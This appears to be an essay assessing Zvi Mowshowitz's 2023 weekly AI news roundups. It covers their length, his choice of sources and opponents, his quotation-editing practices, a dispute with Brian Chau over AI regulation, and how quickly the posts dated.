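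In the same review, Zvi estimated how few people click on links. The reader who questioned that figure also argued that, even if it was right, Zvi should be careful about acting on it, because the quality of his readership would probably fall if he stopped linking to his sources. That seems right, because a link is useful even to people who never click it if someone else does and reports a mistake.

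The subscriber who had followed Mowshowitz since early Covid called the AI roundups "massive" in an undated comment and had given up on reading every post, but put this down to the subject and thanked him.

Mowshowitz tried to shorten the roundups. In *AI #37*, from November 2023, he moved OpenAI's developer conference into a separate post, found the roundup still unusually long, and swore, "and this time I mean it", to raise his threshold for including things. Four weeks later, in *AI #41*, he conceded that he was not cutting fast enough to keep pace. He had also published three separate posts that week. He told readers to be sure to read the one on Google's new model, Gemini, and said they could skip the other two if the subjects weren't relevant to them. Separate posts make it easier for readers to choose, but they don't reduce the amount of reading for anyone who wants everything.

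His answer to these objections is that nobody has to read everything. AI #41 advised readers with limited time to go to the sections that interested them, and the table of contents listed the most important sections in bold. This works well for someone who follows regulation or image generation, since the same headings appeared every week.

It works less well for readers who can't tell in advance what matters. When one story dominated the week, the introduction could solve this, and *AI #39* opened by telling readers to focus first on the fight over OpenAI's board. In other weeks they had to rely on the contents list, where one entry in *AI #41* began "New Q, who dis?" Regular readers would have recognised the running joke about a rumoured OpenAI project called Q*, but a newcomer would not have known whether to read the entry. The bold type helps, but it marks whole sections, so readers can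 easily miss an important item in a minor one. Using it also means relying on Mowshowitz's opinion of what is important, which some people doubted.

### One person's choice of news

Mowshowitz wrote the roundups alone, and he decided what counted as news and which of his opponents to quote. He feared that AI would kill everyone, and he found much of his material on Twitter. His headings reflected his main concern, with people who disagreed with him about extinction usually appearing under "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone".

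At least once, his views on risk limited what he published. In *AI #40*, he collected other people's theories about Q* and said he was confused by it. He stopped there, partly because he did not want to "accidentally figure something out in public". He was open about this, but a writer who thought the technology was harmless would have continued.

Following the news through Twitter could also leave gaps. In *Roon also lays down the beats*, Zvi noted that people kept saying they had almost fallen for AI scams, but he had yet to hear from anyone who had lost money. A reader replied with a Reuters story from May 2023 about someone who had lost a lot.

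Criticism of the series by named writers in 2023 is hard to find. The clearest example comes from Brian Chau, a writer who opposed AI regulation, and even he was responding to one passage. Chau had posted a Twitter thread, with more than 500,000 views, claiming that a paper on regulating the most advanced AI models proposed totalitarianism. In AI #39, Mowshowitz called the thread "disingenuous" and the proposal "a completely ordinary regulatory regime". He compared talk of totalitarianism to denying that the US government may collect income tax, and told people who talked that way to "get a grip". He had also asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whose answer was about as harsh on Chau as his own, but that is a weak check on his judgment.

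Chau's newsletter, From the New World, also ran *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, an article about the paper. It appears to make the same case as the thread, perhaps in different words.

Mowshowitz was right about the word "totalitarianism". Chau concedes in his article that the plan targets AI and hardware companies and leaves normal users alone, whereas totalitarianism usually means state control of nearly all of life. Chau also ended with a mock quotation in which the paper's authors call freedom "the enemy". But he had a more serious argument, which was that he expected regulators to capture the companies and then use them to censor individuals, as he believed had happened with social media. Calling the proposal ordinary doesn't answer that. Mowshowitz did agree that regulation tends to favour insiders and large companies, and suggested that the two of them could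 fight this together on at least 90% of issues.

Mowshowitz was less fair about biological weapons. In the From the New World article, Chau wrote that the limiting factor in designing them is "equipment, safety, and not killing yourself with them". Mowshowitz took Chau to be saying, apparently, that no amount of expertise or intelligence makes it significantly easier to create a dangerous pathogen. That is a much stronger claim, since someone can think equipment is the main obstacle and still accept that expertise helps. If the thread was worded like the article, Mowshowitz overstated Chau's position, though he phrased his reading as a question.

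The following week, in AI #40, he reported that Chau had responded "unkindly", stood by what he had written and let Chau have the last word. It was decent of him to mention the response, but he put it in the section on people who weren't worried, near the end of a very long post. Anyone who took his advice to read selectively could easily have seen the attack and missed the response.

LessWrong readers challenged another passage in that issue. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had interpreted a quotation from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, as support for human extinction. Schmidhuber had asked people to think of humanity as "a small stepping stone, not the last one" towards greater complexity, but he did not say that humans would die out. One reader objected that more complex things could exist without human extinction, and that Schmidhuber had been talking about AI doing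 science. Another thought the quotation did point to extinction, but only if one also assumed that smarter machines would end up in control and that this would be fatal for humans.

That reader also noted that Mowshowitz had complained in the same issue about accelerationists (people who want AI developed as fast as possible) comparing their opponents to terrorists. The reader wrote that it would be great if people were also more hesitant to accuse others of "wanting omnicide". Email subscribers would not have seen any of this unless they went to LessWrong.

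Supporters of open models argued with him there too. Mowshowitz had asked why people who release their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, say that liability for harm would hurt them more than others. A reader of *AI #42* answered that, unlike companies with closed models, they don't profit from the good their models do. This is a reasonable argument, since they would still have to pay for the harm.

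Mowshowitz did engage with his opponents, though. AI #40 took its title from an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who wanted to speed up most technology, especially technology that helps people defend themselves. Mowshowitz summarised the essay at length, agreed with most of it, and explained why he thought it failed in the case of AI. He thought Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was very wrong about existential risk, but defended his right to an opinion on it. From the first issue, Mowshowitz had also warned readers that he would sometimes state his views without defending them, and told them to form their own.

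### Edited quotations and unchecked facts

If one person chooses the news, it matters how accurately he reports it. On his current About page, Mowshowitz says that he fixes typos and capitalisation in quotations, changes paragraph breaks and turns text into numbered lists, usually without marking the changes. He promises an ellipsis where he condenses a quotation, but also says he typically doesn't mark edits "for length and readability", so it isn't clear how many cuts a reader would notice. He asks anyone who thinks he has misrepresented them to get in touch. He says he can't check everything and isn't sure whether he makes too many errors or too few.

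This page dates from well after 2023, so he may have worked differently that year. He called himself an amateur in AI #1 and now considers himself a journalist.

These rules are sensible for someone writing this much this fast, but they depend on readers checking the original source "when in doubt and where it matters", as he tells them to. He estimates that about three-quarters of readers don't click a single link in a giant post.

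Relying on readers to catch problems works when the right expert responds, as two cases from 2022 show. When Mowshowitz criticised the tactics of an AI that played the board game Diplomacy, the man who built it disagreed in the comments, and Mowshowitz added the opposing view to his post. He had to retract and unpublish another post, about a colonoscopy trial. He hadn't tried hard enough to get feedback from the right people, and had read too much into the lack of objections. A weekly roundup covers dozens of subjects, and the right expert won't respond on all of them.

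In that year's review, Zvi was also suspicious of how often he still agreed with his earlier views, and worried that he did not change his mind enough.

### How soon the posts went out of date

The bluntest complaint about the short life of Mowshowitz's work came from a reader of that same review, before the AI series existed. This reader mostly avoided his posts "for the same reasons I avoid the news", and found them worse than the news in some ways, because the reader agreed with them so strongly and they were full of "look how irrational people are" bait. The complaint is as much about tone as about news. Such a reader had no obvious reason to come back for the AI roundups, which were weekly and in which Mowshowitz was often exasperated with people.

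The reader was replying to Mowshowitz's regret that so much of his writing that year was "clearly ephemeral". He wished he had focused his posts on things that would last, and he had wanted to write more that his long-term thinking could build on. He planned to write shorter or more lasting posts in 2023, but two months later he began a weekly news series instead.

A comment on the review shows how readers can be left with outdated information when nobody follows up on the news. One of Zvi's most visited posts of 2022 was about the Canadian government freezing the bank accounts of people linked to a protest. Ten months later, a reader asked him whether the accounts were still frozen, then found on Wikipedia that the government had revoked the power two days after the post. The review had mentioned the freeze again without mentioning that the power was revoked.

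Despite his regret, Mowshowitz thought that lasting posts would probably have had fewer readers and been worse at the time, and that people looking back have distorted views of what they should have done. His traffic figures only partly support him. Only three of the eight posts he thought most important for the future were among his ten most visited of 2022, but by a rough count, half of those ten were not about the news. These included a book review, a guide to using Twitter and the most visited post, on car seats.

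His later judgment of his AI posts is a better test. In 2023 he picked 11 that he thought were worth recommending to new subscribers. One was from 2022, and none was a weekly roundup. When Mowshowitz went back to the list in 2026, he named five subjects that events had overtaken:

| Subject of the post | His comment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The UK's AI summit | The summits "essentially failed" |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | Also "essentially failed" |
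| AI companies' responsible scaling policies | Now "something very different" |
| AutoGPT, an early AI agent | "Seems quaint" |
| Google's Gemini 1.0 | "A distant memory" |

The posts he still recommends include his account of the OpenAI board crisis, his practical advice for people worried about AI, and an essay on why some people oppose slowing AI down at all. These posts explain an event or make an argument, while the five that became outdated covered particular policies and products.

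These were his own picks, so the ordinary contents of the roundups probably dated faster. *AI #27*, from the end of August 2023, opened with reports that Google would release Gemini in December. Users of the prediction market Manifold gave an 82% chance that it would come out that year, and Mowshowitz agreed. Gemini did come out in December, so the item was useful for about three months to anyone who wanted to prepare. By 2026 even his full post on the model was obsolete. That doesn't make it a bad item, since people don't usually expect news to be worth reading three years later.

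The better criticism is that Mowshowitz could have spent the time writing something else. In 2026 he was sad to have moved away from writing lasting posts, and could think of only two to add to his list of the best. The roundup format doesn't entirely explain this, since he says his roundups on children and fertility remain relevant. He also believes many sections of the weekly AI posts are still "highly relevant", but someone would have to go through them all to find those sections. At 10,000 words an issue, the 44 issues from 2023 alone would take about 29 hours to read.
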